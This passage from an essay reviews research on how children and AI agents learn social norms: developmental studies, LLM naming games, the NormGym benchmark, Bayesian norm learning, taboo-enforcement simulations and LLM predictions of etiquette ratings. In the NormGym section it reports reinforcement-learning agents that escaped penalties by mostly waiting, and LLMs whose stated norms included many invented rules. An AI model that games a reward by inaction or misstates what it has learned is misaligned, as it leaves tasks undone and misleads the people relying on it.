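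Partington and colleagues designed their island experiment to separate this account from statistical learning. Since both groups behaved alike, an automatic response to group behaviour could not explain any difference between conditions, which varied only in how much of the population belonged to the group that supplied the violations. The researchers tested 480 adults online and 120 children aged 5 to 8 over video calls, and asked them whether a member of the other group who wore the same item was also breaking the rule. These are the shares of answers that extended the rule to the other group, next to the predictions for a Bayesian learner with no initial preference:

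| Share of the island in the sampled group | Unbiased Bayesian | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | not tested |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |

The tribal account does not predict that adults' answers would vary with group size. Adults were also biased towards inclusive rules, and children even more so, which is roughly the opposite of tribalism.

Partington and colleagues suggest that people have a prior favouring inclusive rules, but no single prior fits the adult figures. If each percentage is the probability that a typical adult gave the inclusive rule, that adult must have started out thinking it about 240 times as likely as the narrow one in the 20% condition, but only about twice as likely in the 80% condition. A mixture of people fits better. If 28% of adults always assumed that a rule binds everyone and the rest were unbiased Bayesians,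 the expected figures would be 28%, 32% and 49%, which are fairly close to the actual results. The results may therefore reflect how many people weigh the evidence at all more than how a typical person weighs it.

Age also mattered when the violations came from the 20% minority. The 7- and 8-year-olds restricted the rule to that group in 33% of scorable trials and applied it to everyone in 24%, while the 5- and 6-year-olds restricted it in 8% and applied it to everyone in 62%. In the 80% condition, the two age groups gave similar answers. The younger children did better when the experimenter asked them to state the rule, since the rules they stated did depend on the size of the group. The researchers excluded 22% of the children's trials because the child had not applied the rule even to another member of the sampled group, so some children may have found the task confusing.

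These findings don't rule out group bias in real life. Roberts and colleagues gave children general statements about groups, while Partington and colleagues gave them labelled violations, and children may treat the two differently. In an earlier meta-analysis covering 1,369 children, Partington and colleagues found that children's answers in such experiments were sensitive to the evidence they had received. Even so, tribalism could affect what evidence reaches a child.

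### The argument from the poverty of the stimulus

The best-known case for innate structure comes from linguistics. Noam Chomsky argued that children end up knowing more grammar than they could have worked out from the sentences they hear, so some of that knowledge must be innate. John Mikhail makes the same kind of argument about morality in *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus* (2008), a reply to the philosopher Chandra Sripada. It goes roughly like this:

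1. Adults, and even young children, judge unfamiliar cases in ways that fit a complex set of abstract principles, rather like those of a legal code.
2. Nobody teaches children these principles, and imitation or ordinary socialisation would not supply them.
3. No general-purpose way of learning could get from the evidence children have to the principles they end up with.
4. So some of this knowledge may be innate.

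The first premise depends on what one thinks children learn. According to Mikhail, Sripada pictured a list of simple commands, such as to share one's toys, which would need no special explanation. Mikhail's evidence for something richer includes the trolley problems in *Universal moral grammar*. Most people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people to a track with one, but impermissible to push a man into its path to save the five. Mikhail explains both judgements by unconscious knowledge of two legal rules. One prohibits intentional battery, roughly deliberate harmful contact with another person. The other, the principle of double effect, may permit a harm that one foresees as a side effect even where the same harm would be impermissible as a means. People who make these judgements usually can't state either rule. Mikhail says that the evidence offers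 "at least modest support" for an innate moral faculty, but that none of it is conclusive.

On the second premise, Partington and colleagues cite Wright and Bartsch's analysis of conversations between parents and children, which suggests that young children rarely receive explicit instruction about moral rules. The instruction they do receive is mostly "no!" and "don't!". A nativist can point out that nobody could infer the principle of double effect from such commands.

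Nichols looks at much the same evidence and draws the opposite conclusion. He accepts that people know a lot about rules that nobody has stated to them, but denies the third premise. As May explains, Nichols also relies on recorded conversations in which adults mostly tell children what the children themselves should or shouldn't do, and these corrections are the evidence a statistical learner needs. One example is the distinction between intended and foreseen harm. One child makes a classmate cry to create a diversion, and another sets off the fire alarm, knowing that it will make a classmate cry. The outcomes people bring about intentionally are a subset of those they foresee. If the violations that adults point out are nearly all intentional, the size principle favours a rule against intentional harm alone. The child can therefore learn the distinction without being taught it and without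 an innate moral rule. *Rational rules* (Nichols 2021) gives similar statistical explanations for four features of norms: people read a rule as act-based, expect the next rule to be act-based, take whatever is not prohibited to be permitted, and treat some norms as universal and others as relative to a group.

I think Nichols's reply succeeds against the third premise as stated, because it describes a general method for learning some subtle distinctions from plausible evidence. But it leaves much of the nativist position intact. His learner already has the concepts of an agent, an intention and a cause, and her candidates include both the narrow rule and the wide one. She can use the size principle to choose between these rules, but not to come up with them. The experiments also show only that people with years of experience *can* learn this way, not that small children do. And the four features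 are a small part of what Mikhail wants to explain. He also wants to explain duties to rescue and prohibitions on unreasonable risk, where the learner must weigh an act against its alternatives.

Every learner has to start with some assumptions, so showing that children do gives nativists very little support. The open question is whether those assumptions are specifically about norms. The concepts of intention and cause also help predict what people will do next, and a child who had them for that purpose could use them to learn rules.

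### Noticing that there is a norm at all

Sripada and the philosopher Stephen Stich are nativists of a different sort from Mikhail. As Heyes describes their 2006 model, they take two mechanisms specialised for norms to be innate, but say little about whether any particular norm is. The first mechanism picks up behavioural cues that a norm exists, works out its content and passes this to the second. The second stores the rules, detects violations, and makes the person want both to comply and to punish those who don't. Sripada and Stich also suggest that the first mechanism has built-in biases, for instance towards copying prestigious people or the majority, which make some norms easier to acquire than others.

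Their evidence is that every culture has norms, that norms mattered a great deal in human evolution, that normative behaviour appears early, and that people comply with norms and punish violators even when they gain nothing by it. In anonymous one-off games, for example, players give away more than they have to, and some pay to punish players who contributed nothing to a common fund. Nichols explains the wish to comply in a less specialised way, proposing that humans are built to follow rules in general.

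In 2011 Marco Schmidt, Hannes Rakoczy and Michael Tomasello showed 3-year-olds an adult doing something new with an object, without saying that this was the right way to do it. A puppet then did something else with the object. Children protested if the adult had acted as though her action was familiar, but mostly didn't if she had seemed to be making it up on the spot. Whether she had seemed to be teaching them made no difference. In 2016 Schmidt, Tomasello and other colleagues found that 3-year-olds would infer a norm from a single spontaneous action and enforce it on a puppet, even though the adult had done nothing to suggest that a norm existed.

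Children come to believe that there is a right way to do something from about as little evidence as possible, partly because they infer norms too readily. In the 2016 experiment, they inferred a norm where none existed. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulated learner had the same weakness, finding most of the real norms in its small world along with many false ones. A child who learns this way will need correction to drop false norms as well as to learn real ones.

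Heyes doubts that such findings show anything innate and specific to norms. On her account, people rely partly on implicit processes such as reinforcement learning, which they share with other animals and use for many other purposes. They also rely on explicit processes, which children build from reasoning and from thinking about other people's minds. She calls the result a *cognitive gadget*, a specialised way of thinking that a culture passes on and that is effective because cultures have kept the versions that worked. If she is right, parents and teachers give children both the rules and the ability to grasp rules.

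A 3-year-old has already spent three years among people who correct her, so early appearance does not show which view is right. The later milestones that Heyes lists, such as 6-year-olds giving up some of their own resources to punish an unequal division between two other people, don't settle the question either. Differences in upbringing would be better evidence. If children build their understanding of norms from social interaction, those who hear little talk about right and wrong should be slower to protest at the puppet, whereas an innate mechanism should need little more than exposure to other people's behavior. Heyes complains that the two camps hardly ever test their theories against each other, and she offers her account, a reasonable alternative that is not yet established, as a framework for doing so.

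### Moral rules and conventional rules

Children also seem to sort the rules they learn. The psychologist Elliot Turiel and his collaborators asked children about familiar transgressions and then changed the circumstances. Would it be all right to hit someone if the teacher said so? Would it be all right to wear pyjamas to school if the teacher said so? Even quite young children tended to say that hitting would still be wrong and that pyjamas would be fine. Turiel concluded that children treat moral rules, which concern harm, fairness and rights, as independent of authority and valid everywhere, while they treat conventional rules as local arrangements that somebody could change. (Turiel's "conventional" rules include many that count as social norms here, because people enforce them.)

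If children reliably sorted rules like this, a child who saw that a rule prevented harm could also infer that it applied in other schools and that no teacher could suspend it. Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues challenged this in 2007. They suspected that the pattern reflected the schoolyard examples researchers had used, and asked adults about harmful acts in other settings, such as an officer whipping a drunken sailor. Many participants who condemned whipping on a modern ship thought it acceptable on a ship three hundred years ago, when it was common and legal. For these people, a rule against a plainly harmful act depended on the time and on what the authorities allowed.

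Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on harm. They found that people use the amount of agreement about a claim as evidence of whether it is true universally or only relative to a group. May illustrates the reasoning with a child in Australia who learns that July is a winter month. When people in films call July a summer month, she can conclude that each claim is true of its own hemisphere. Similarly, a child who never hears anyone defend hitting has reason to think that the rule against hitting applies everywhere, and one who knows that schools differ about clothes has reason to think that dress rules are local. This would also fit the sailors, since participants presumably knew that people once disagreed about flogging. If children rely on consensus, they need to know what people elsewhere think to tell how widely a rule applies,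 and can't work it out from a single violation, however harmful.

### Where people need telling

Evidence that is enough to teach one feature of a norm may not help with another. A 3-year-old who sees one confident action can conclude that there is a right way to do something. Adults can infer from a single reprimand that a rule prohibits an act, and from a list of prohibitions that other acts are allowed. Learners make these guesses unless something contradicts them, and the guesses are usually good.

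When a learner's guess about a rule is wrong, someone has to supply the evidence that corrects it. Care workers can breach many of their duties by failing to act, such as by not answering a bell or not reporting a bruise. A newcomer who hears only about colleagues' wrong actions will tend not to learn that such omissions are wrong unless her supervisor mentions one. It is harder to learn that a rule binds only some people. After four examples that all came from a small minority, more than a quarter of adults' answers still applied the rule to everyone, as 5- and 6-year-olds usually did. It would be safer to tell a young child explicitly that only the nurses may open the cupboard.

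Exceptions pose a different problem, because people rarely state them. Nichols thinks that children learn most basic rules from adults telling them, and that no decent parent would leave a child to discover them through punishment. May partly agrees, but notes that parents who say "don't lie" seldom explain white lies. He suggests that children learn such exceptions slowly, by noticing that nobody punishes a white lie and that being told one hardly hurts. This takes many occasions and requires other people to respond differently to white lies than to other lies.

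*Learning social rules* objects to Nichols that people can know exactly what a rule covers without knowing what it is for. It may be rational to learn whatever rules other people teach us, but someone who did only that could never notice that a rule had a loophole, or that a right to vote reserved for men served no purpose that applied only to men. A newcomer who knows that a rule against leaving gates open exists to stop residents wandering off can also apply it to a ground-floor window that nobody has mentioned. She could not have learned this from examples of open gates alone, because a narrower rule that covers only gates fits all of them.

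May raises a related difficulty about adults. In recent decades American attitudes to gay people changed quickly across age groups and religious denominations. He doubts that this happened because authorities taught a wider rule or simply because younger people replaced older ones. Many people learned that a child, a friend or a colleague was gay, and found that they could not respect that person's relationship while condemning others just like it. They revised the norm themselves by reasoning about whether their judgements were consistent.

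## Arbitrary local rules: learning a convention by taking part

The snack queue ought to be the easiest of the four care-home rules for an artificial agent, because the staff agree about it and anyone who can see the room can apply it. But it would make a poor test of learning. A *large language model* (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text, usually with further training to follow instructions, and its training text contains many descriptions of queues. An LLM that stood in the right place might only be drawing on those descriptions. Researchers who want to know whether an agent can learn a norm by taking part therefore invent norms that it is unlikely to have learned from text.

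### Agreeing on a letter

In the simplest experiments, there is no established group to join. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of an LLM play a naming game. On each turn, two randomly chosen copies each named a letter from the same list of ten. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each copy's prompt contained its last five turns but did not mention that it belonged to a population. This is a coordination problem in Lewis's sense, with ten equally good solutions.

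Three of the four models settled on a single letter by about round 15, while Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Populations of 200 also converged on one letter. When the copies could choose from the whole alphabet, they always settled on A, but this was less impressive because nearly all of them started with A.

The copies did not have to learn much. When the list contained only Q and M, a copy of Llama 3.1 that had just matched its first partner repeated its letter 99% of the time, and one that had just failed switched 97% of the time. A newcomer with these habits that joined a settled population would usually adopt the convention after one failure at most. The prompt listed every option, and the copies found out immediately after each turn whether they had matched.

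Populations tended to settle on M, even though Q and M earned the same reward. Copies with no history chose M 51% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, so nobody could have predicted this outcome from a single copy's first choice. By their third turn, copies chose M 56% of the time. The difference came from mixed histories. A copy that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time, whereas a copy with the mirror-image history chose Q only 45% of the time. Small asymmetries like this built up as the copies met one another.

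Ashery and colleagues then added copies that always gave the losing letter. The share of the population needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. A comparable experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%. Populations of Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter even without these copies. By Simons and Zollman's graded standard, M was therefore a less arbitrary convention than Q.

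The result was a convention but not a social norm. No copy reproached another, and both partners lost 50 points, whichever of them had departed from the usual letter. More broadly, *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) criticises research on groups of LLMs for often treating converging behaviour as proof that a norm has emerged. It calls for experiments that make the agents' expectations observable, to help separate conventions from norms as Bicchieri defines them. Some experiments do include enforcement. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), describes LLM agents that, through conversation, developed *metanorms*, which are norms for punishing those who fail to punish violators.

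### Joining a community that already has a rule

A newcomer to a care home cannot settle the rules by compromise, because everyone else already follows them. Li and colleagues designed NormGym for this situation. The newcomer enters a simulated café, a grid of cells, with five to nine other agents. It has an errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving by a particular door, and at each step it moves one cell or waits. It earns 10 points for each half of the errand. It loses 5 points for a collision and 20 for violating the community's norm, so one violation cancels the reward for the whole errand. Simple planning programs control the other agents, nearly all of which follow the norm.

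There are 50 norms in four families:

- *access* norms restrict where an agent may go, for example by forbidding everyone to leave by the left door;
- *procedure* norms restrict how or when it may move, for example only on even-numbered turns;
- *coordination* norms fix the shape of the queue at the counter, which may have to zigzag;
- *allocation* norms share out doors, seats or space, for example by sending agents in orange shirts to one door and agents in green shirts to another.

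All 50 are procedural norms in the wider sense used so far, because they depend only on features that are easy to observe, such as place, timing and shirt colour.

The newcomer has 200 steps in which to learn. At each step it writes down its best guess at the norm and how confident it is. The researchers then freeze the final guess and set six new errands under the same norm, three in the café and three in another building, such as a bank or a library. They arrange these errands so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. *Joint success* means finishing the errand without a single violation. These are the percentages for the three strongest models, with two comparisons:

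| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All, café | All, new building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Best human attempt (25 norms) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 |

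Four smaller models scored between 0% and 3.3% in the café.

The errands were easy for the best models. Opus 5 reached 95.7% of its goals in the café, and a planning program that ignored the norm reached all of them, though it never achieved joint success. Joint success is a strict measure, since an agent that gets 99% of its moves right will still break the norm at least once in about a quarter of 30-move errands. But strictness explains little of the shortfall, because GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 44.0% to 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm. It could follow most of these norms and had mainly failed to work out what they were. What the models did learn carried over to a new building, where the scores of the two best models fell by only three or four points.

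The ranking of the models is less certain. Each model had one learning period per norm and used its final guess in all three café errands, so the overall scores rest on 50 learning periods and each has a standard error of up to about seven points. Luck could easily explain the 11-point gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores. The family scores are even less certain, because each family has only 11 to 16 norms. Even so, Opus 5 did so much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at queues, and apparently worse at allocation, that it would be rash to say which family is hardest for LLMs in general.

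The human figure is easy to misread. Fifty people each attempted two norms from a set of 25, so about four people attempted each norm, and the table reports the best performance among them. Suppose that exactly four people tried each norm and that each had the same independent chance p of success. The best of the four would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − p)⁴,

which comes to 88% when p is only 41%. If instead some norms were easy for everybody and the rest impossible, p could be as high as 88%. An average participant may therefore have done worse than Opus 5 or much better. Li and colleagues collected this figure to check that people can solve the tasks, and it is good evidence of that and of nothing more.

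NormGym is also easier than a real café in some ways and harder in others. Every violation immediately produced a red cross on the right agent, and nobody received one by mistake. A newcomer to a care home gets late, ambiguous frowns and may have to learn several norms at once. But people rarely enforce rules as odd as a ban on moving on every third turn. Someone who knows real cafés would think of a ban on using the staff door long before that, so the priors that normally speed up learning are of little use in NormGym. It may therefore underestimate how well the same models would learn an ordinary local custom, especially one that resembles something in their training text.

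### What changed the models' minds

The better models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps but little after that, although the models kept breaking the norm and being penalized. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the accuracy of the guesses, and human raters agreed with about 70% of the scores they checked. Many final guesses included much that was not part of the norm. Of the separate rules in Opus 5's guesses, 43% were invented and another 29% only repeated the instructions. For one queueing norm, for example, it correctly described how to join the line and move up, but added a compulsory exit route and several areas to avoid.

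The newcomer's guesses improved most after it broke a norm itself, less after it saw other agents break one, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. Li and colleagues consider this a serious weakness, because a newcomer should be able to learn a norm without first breaking it. Most human participants reported relying on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

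But the order alone does not prove that anything is wrong. A newcomer usually acts on its current guess, so a penalty for its own move suggests that the guess is wrong, whereas another agent's penalty may fit the guess. A compliant move is also weaker evidence than a sanction, as the case of singing in the corridor showed. Even an ideal learner might change its mind least after each compliant move, yet still learn a great deal from hundreds of them.

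In a case that Li and colleagues present as typical, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed from step 40 to step 96 that agents must not move within six cells of an agent from another group. This mistake is harder to excuse, because other agents made 173 such moves during that time, about three per step, without a penalty. NormGym marks every violation, so one of these moves should have refuted the guess. Even a learner who thought that one violation in five went unpunished should have cut the odds on the guess by a factor of 125 after three unpenalized moves, because 0.2³ is 1/125. The model revised its guess only when it was penalized itself.

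The prompt may partly explain why the model learned mostly from its own penalties. Li and colleagues describe the model's context as holding the ten most recent steps and a lasting record of observed violations. In their prompt template, however, that record contains only the model's own violations, up to five of them. Other agents' penalties appeared only as red crosses in the current picture, and disappeared after one step unless the model mentioned them in its reasoning.

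But poor memory cannot fully explain the 173 moves. At each step, the model had the other agents' previous and current positions in text and a picture showing their shirt colours and any red crosses. It could have found a counterexample without remembering earlier steps, but only by comparing the text with the picture, and it may have failed at that rather than at reasoning about norms. A version that recorded everyone's penalties in text would help separate these explanations.

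### Inferring a rule from what others pass up

A machine can learn norms from other agents' compliance. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan placed a learner among apple-gatherers, and it learned their norms without seeing any sanctions, using a method called *Bayesian rule induction*.

1. The learner starts with a list of candidate norms, each in a form that a program can check. A prohibition combines an action with a forbidden result, such as moving onto a cell that contains apples and lies in someone else's territory. An obligation consists of a trigger, a required result and a deadline. For example, if a cleaner finds the river more than 30% dirty, the cleaner must clean it within 20 steps.
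2. For each candidate, the learner puts itself in the position of an agent it is watching. It calculates how valuable each available action would be to that agent, given what the agent wants, and subtracts a cost from any action that would break the candidate norm.
3. It converts these values into predictions. The probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its value, so agents usually choose the best action but sometimes make mistakes.
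4. It compares the prediction with what the agent does, and uses Bayes's rule to raise or lower the probability of the norm.
5. Once that probability is high enough, the learner follows the norm itself.

Suppose an agent is standing beside an apple in a neighbour's territory. Taking the apple is worth 2 to the agent and walking on is worth 0. If no norm protects the apple, the agent should walk on with probability 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12. If a norm does protect it and breaking the norm lowers the payoff by 5, taking the apple is worth −3, and the agent should walk on with probability 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 0.95. Seeing the agent walk on therefore multiplies a learner's odds in favour of the norm by 0.95/0.12, or about 8. A learner that starts with a probability of 0.05 for the norm would raise it to 0.30 after one such event, 0.77 after two and 0.96 after three. Seeing the agent take the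 apple would instead divide the odds by nearly 19.

The learner does not need to see anyone punished, because an agent is unlikely to leave an apple unless something is stopping it. But as with the untouched cakes, the learner needs to know what the agent wants.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan simplify the calculation by having the learner assume that everyone else already knows the norms. It can then treat their behaviour as direct evidence of the norms, without working out what each agent believes about them. The assumption is false when the others are newcomers too, as when the researchers put three learners together with no experienced agents. Each learner tried out norms in proportion to how probable it thought they were. When one learner tried a norm, the others saw it give up something valuable, became more confident that the norm existed, and began to follow it themselves. The three converged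 on shared norms without any enforcement, though many of these norms served no purpose.

This learner started with more information than the LLMs in NormGym, so it would be unfair to conclude that it is better at learning norms. Its list of 68 candidates included every true norm, and it had a reasonable model of what the other agents wanted. The LLMs had to think of the candidates themselves, and their prompts did not give the other agents' goals. The two approaches may complement each other, since an LLM can suggest plausible norms and a Bayesian calculation would not leave out 173 counterexamples. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan propose using LLMs to supply the prior.

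Robots could similarly learn norms by watching people comply with them. Li and colleagues mention *inverse constrained reinforcement learning*, a family of methods for inferring the constraints on a task from demonstrations by experts who respect those constraints. If a robot knew where care workers were going and repeatedly saw them take the long way round a rug, it could infer a constraint that nobody had stated.

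Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn more reward, did badly in NormGym. Li and colleagues trained separate agents for each norm, each for a million steps. Without penalties for violations and collisions, these agents finished nearly every errand in the café but usually broke the norm. With the penalties, they waited on 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of the test errands they did nothing but wait. Waiting let them avoid penalties without learning the norm. Their joint success in the café was 8% with one type of network and 13% with another.

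### Training, and the trouble with copying

More suitable training might teach an LLM to learn norms from others. Li and colleagues tried this with a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, training it on 33 of the norms and testing it on the other 17. Training the model both to choose permissible actions and to judge other agents' proposed actions worked best, raising joint success from 0% to 13.7% (7 of 51 test errands). Training on actions alone produced one success, and training on judgements alone produced none.

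The model did learn the exercises. After the combined training, it correctly judged 83.6% of other agents' moves under norms it had not trained on, compared with 53.4% for the untrained model. Yet in the full simulation, its guesses still hardly changed in response to what other agents did. This may be because each exercise gave the model the history of an episode, including the penalties observed so far, and a single question to answer about it. In the simulation, the model had to collect that evidence itself over 200 steps, with a short memory. Results from a model this small are also a poor guide to what the same training would do for Opus 5.

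A newcomer can also fail in the opposite way, by copying others too much. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), which shares two researchers with NormGym, a small LLM joined two others that were discussing difficult multiple-choice questions. The established pair shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's message followed a hidden rule, such as including a tick symbol or replacing "and" with the invented word "drendal". Otherwise they replied "No response." This sanction is much vaguer than a red cross, because the newcomer has to work out which feature was missing from a whole message.

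Newcomers with only a record of their last ten discussions mostly failed to follow the group's rule, even with a version of Claude Sonnet. They did better when a second LLM edited each message to fit the group. With the strongest editor, Gemma 4 31B, 69% of messages followed the rule, compared with about 35% with two weaker ones. The most reliable method was to have the editor imitate the others' messages without first stating a rule.

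This kind of imitation was surprisingly inconsistent. With one editor, messages began with the invented word "gramblix" 62% of the time when the rule required it, but began with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time when that was required, although the two rules are equally simple. Rules that required using a word an exact number of times were among the hardest, but the models may have had trouble counting words rather than learning the rule.

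Wynn and colleagues then gave the established members habits that the group did not enforce. The newcomers copied these as well, and the setups that followed the real rule best tended to copy the habits most. When the second LLM wrote out the rule it had inferred, it often listed the irrelevant habits alongside the real requirement. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models imitate behaviour without working out which parts of it are norms.

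Copying everything can be sensible when it has no downside and "No response" is the only feedback. A newcomer to the care home who isn't sure whether the apron or the badge matters will wear both. To rule out this explanation, Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and gave the established members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. A selective learner would have dropped the sonnet and kept the tick symbol. Instead, performance fell steeply on both the questions and the rule, by more than half for the strongest editor. In an experiment by Stefanie Keupp and colleagues, children handled a similar choice better, copying fewer pointless actions when copying had a downside.

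A test in NormGym was more encouraging. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and made all the other agents share an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still scored perfectly on six of the eight, and it never mistook the habit for the norm. On one of the other two, it took the pauses as a sign of rules about queueing and right of way, and missed the real rule about a door. The sample was favourable because it included only norms the model already learned well. But GPT-5.6 Sol is also much stronger than most of the models in *Reading the Room*, and NormGym uses a red cross to show exactly who broke the rule and when. Indiscriminate copying may therefore be common when models are weak and sanctions are vague, but not a general feature of LLMs.

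### Learning to enforce

Newcomers in NormGym can only move or wait, so they cannot sanction anyone. In a real community, a newcomer eventually has to help uphold the norms. Earlier research on "silly rules", enforced norms that don't directly affect anyone's welfare, dealt with this part of the task.

In a 2019 simulation by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Gillian Hadfield, groups with silly rules that were easy to follow kept their members better when something shook confidence in the group's ability to enforce its important rules. Silly rules give people more chances to see whether the group enforces its rules at all. In a care home, serious mistreatment may be so rare that a newcomer never finds out how colleagues respond to it, but within a day she can see whether anybody objects when someone jumps the snack queue.

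Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) asked whether silly rules also help agents to learn, in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*. Their reinforcement-learning agents gathered berries of 24 colours, each berry worth 4 points. One colour was poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps, when it cut the value of every later berry to 1 point. Agents could also fire a "punishing beam", which took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target.

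In one condition there was no taboo, and the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry because the harm came too long after they ate it. In a second condition, an agent that ate the poisonous berry appeared to the others in a different colour, and any agent that hit it with the beam received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. A third condition added the same taboo on a harmless berry. Agents could not see their own change of colour, so they could only learn which berries were taboo by being hit.

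The agents first stopped punishing agents that had done nothing wrong, then got better at hitting violators. They began avoiding the taboo berries only after others could enforce the taboo. Agents that also had the silly taboo, which banned a harmless berry, later ate fewer taboo berries in total and spent less time poisoned, even though twice as many kinds were taboo. Their punishment also remained accurate, while some populations with only the useful taboo went back to punishing at random. Köster and colleagues attribute the benefit to practice, since punishing someone for eating a harmless berry takes the same skills as punishing someone for eating a poisonous one. The harmless taboo also had a drawback, because each successful punishment lost the group 20 points overall. Groups with both taboos had higher total scores only in the middle stages of training.

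These agents learned to enforce a norm without having to judge whether anyone had broken it, because the environment changed the violator's colour. Red crosses gave NormGym's newcomers the same help, but only after the act, and the newcomers had to work out for themselves which acts would produce a cross. A care worker who wants to correct a colleague has no such mark to go by.

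## Everyday etiquette learned from text

Unlike invented norms, most of the ordinary etiquette an LLM needs may already be in its training data. In novels, advice columns and complaints about their neighbours, people write a great deal about how to behave at dinner tables, funerals and job interviews. An LLM trained on this writing might have learned, before it is ever used in a care home, that nobody should take a phone call while feeding a resident. Researchers can test such knowledge by asking people and models about the same behaviour.

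### Guessing what Americans think

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 everyday behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. Each person in a sample of 555 Americans rated a random selection of scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), which gave about 40 ratings per scenario. The researchers then asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating that Americans would give each scenario. They asked five times per scenario and averaged the answers.

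GPT-4.5's estimates differed from the human average by a mean of 0.68 points, less than those of any of the 555 people. People had to answer in whole numbers, but when the researchers rounded the model's estimates too, it was still closer to the average than 553 of them. Three later models did nearly as well under the same restriction. Gemini 2.5 Pro was closer to the average than 98.7% of the people, GPT-5 than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 than 96.0%.

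One possible explanation is that LLMs learn from text written by very many people. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* mentions the view that LLMs are a "distilled form of crowdsourcing", and assumes that an LLM accepts a statement more readily the more often people endorse it in the training data. Such a model would be well suited to guessing averages.

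The models still made some large mistakes. GPT-4.5's worst was to predict 3.02 for waving to a friend in one's own room, which people rated at 7.72. These are the errors on five of the scenarios that GPT-4.5 found hardest, with a minus sign where a model thought the behaviour less appropriate than people did:

| | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
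| Wave to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |
| Read in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Read in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
| Kiss at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Mumble at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |

Only GPT-4.5 had trouble with waving, but several models shared many of the other mistakes. Over all 555 scenarios, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people who rated reading in church thought of hymns and scripture, while most of the models interpreted the phrase as reading a private book. They also suggest that mumbling is the politest way to talk during a film, and that fiction contains more kissing in cinemas than real audiences would welcome. These guesses are plausible, and rewording the scenarios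 would test some of them. For example, if a model's rating rose sharply for "read a hymn in church", the model had probably misinterpreted the original phrase rather than the norm.

### A forecast against a verdict

In this study, accuracy means closeness to the average rating, as the blog post *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025) makes clear. The models were predicting that average, while the people were giving their own ratings. Suppose that 40 people rate eating on a bus. Twenty see nothing wrong with it and answer 8, and twenty hate the smell and answer 4. The average is 6, so a model that answers 6 is exactly right, while all 40 people are off by 2 points, even if they all knew that opinion was evenly split.

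Raters differed enough to matter in the real data. The average rating for a typical scenario had a standard error of 0.32. With 40 ratings, that implies a standard deviation of about 0.32 × √40, or 2.0 points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average rater would be about 1.6 points from the mean. Some of that distance is probably misjudgement and some is sincere disagreement, but the score counts both as error.

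Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that someone rating appropriateness is mainly reporting a shared standard as she perceives it, rather than her own preference, so she and the model are estimating the same thing. This is partly right, since someone who would love to sing at a funeral can still rate singing there as inappropriate. But the defence is weakest where people disagree about the standard itself, and nobody asked these raters what others would say.

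*Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026) reports a later, fairer test by the same four researchers. They asked 320 people to estimate the population's average ratings for the 555 scenarios, and compared the answers with those of six LLMs. The LLMs clearly outperformed the average person. People often gave extreme answers, as if everything were simply right or wrong, even though they were asked for an average. So the models' advantage does not come only from the mismatch between the tasks, although beating the average person is a weaker result than beating all 555 people in the earlier study.

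Pooling the people's estimates improved them dramatically, while pooling the models' estimates helped very little. Suppose that n forecasters make errors of similar size, that the errors average out to zero, and that the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ. The typical error of their average, as a fraction of one forecaster's typical error, is then

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

The models' errors in the 2025 study have an average correlation of about 0.49, so pooling four such models would reduce the error by only about a fifth. Pooling four people whose errors are unrelated would halve it, and pooling forty would reduce it by 84%. Mixed groups of people and LLMs did best, because they make different mistakes. A newcomer who asks a chatbot about manners would therefore gain much more by also asking a few colleagues than by asking a second chatbot.

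### Why nobody can write the full list

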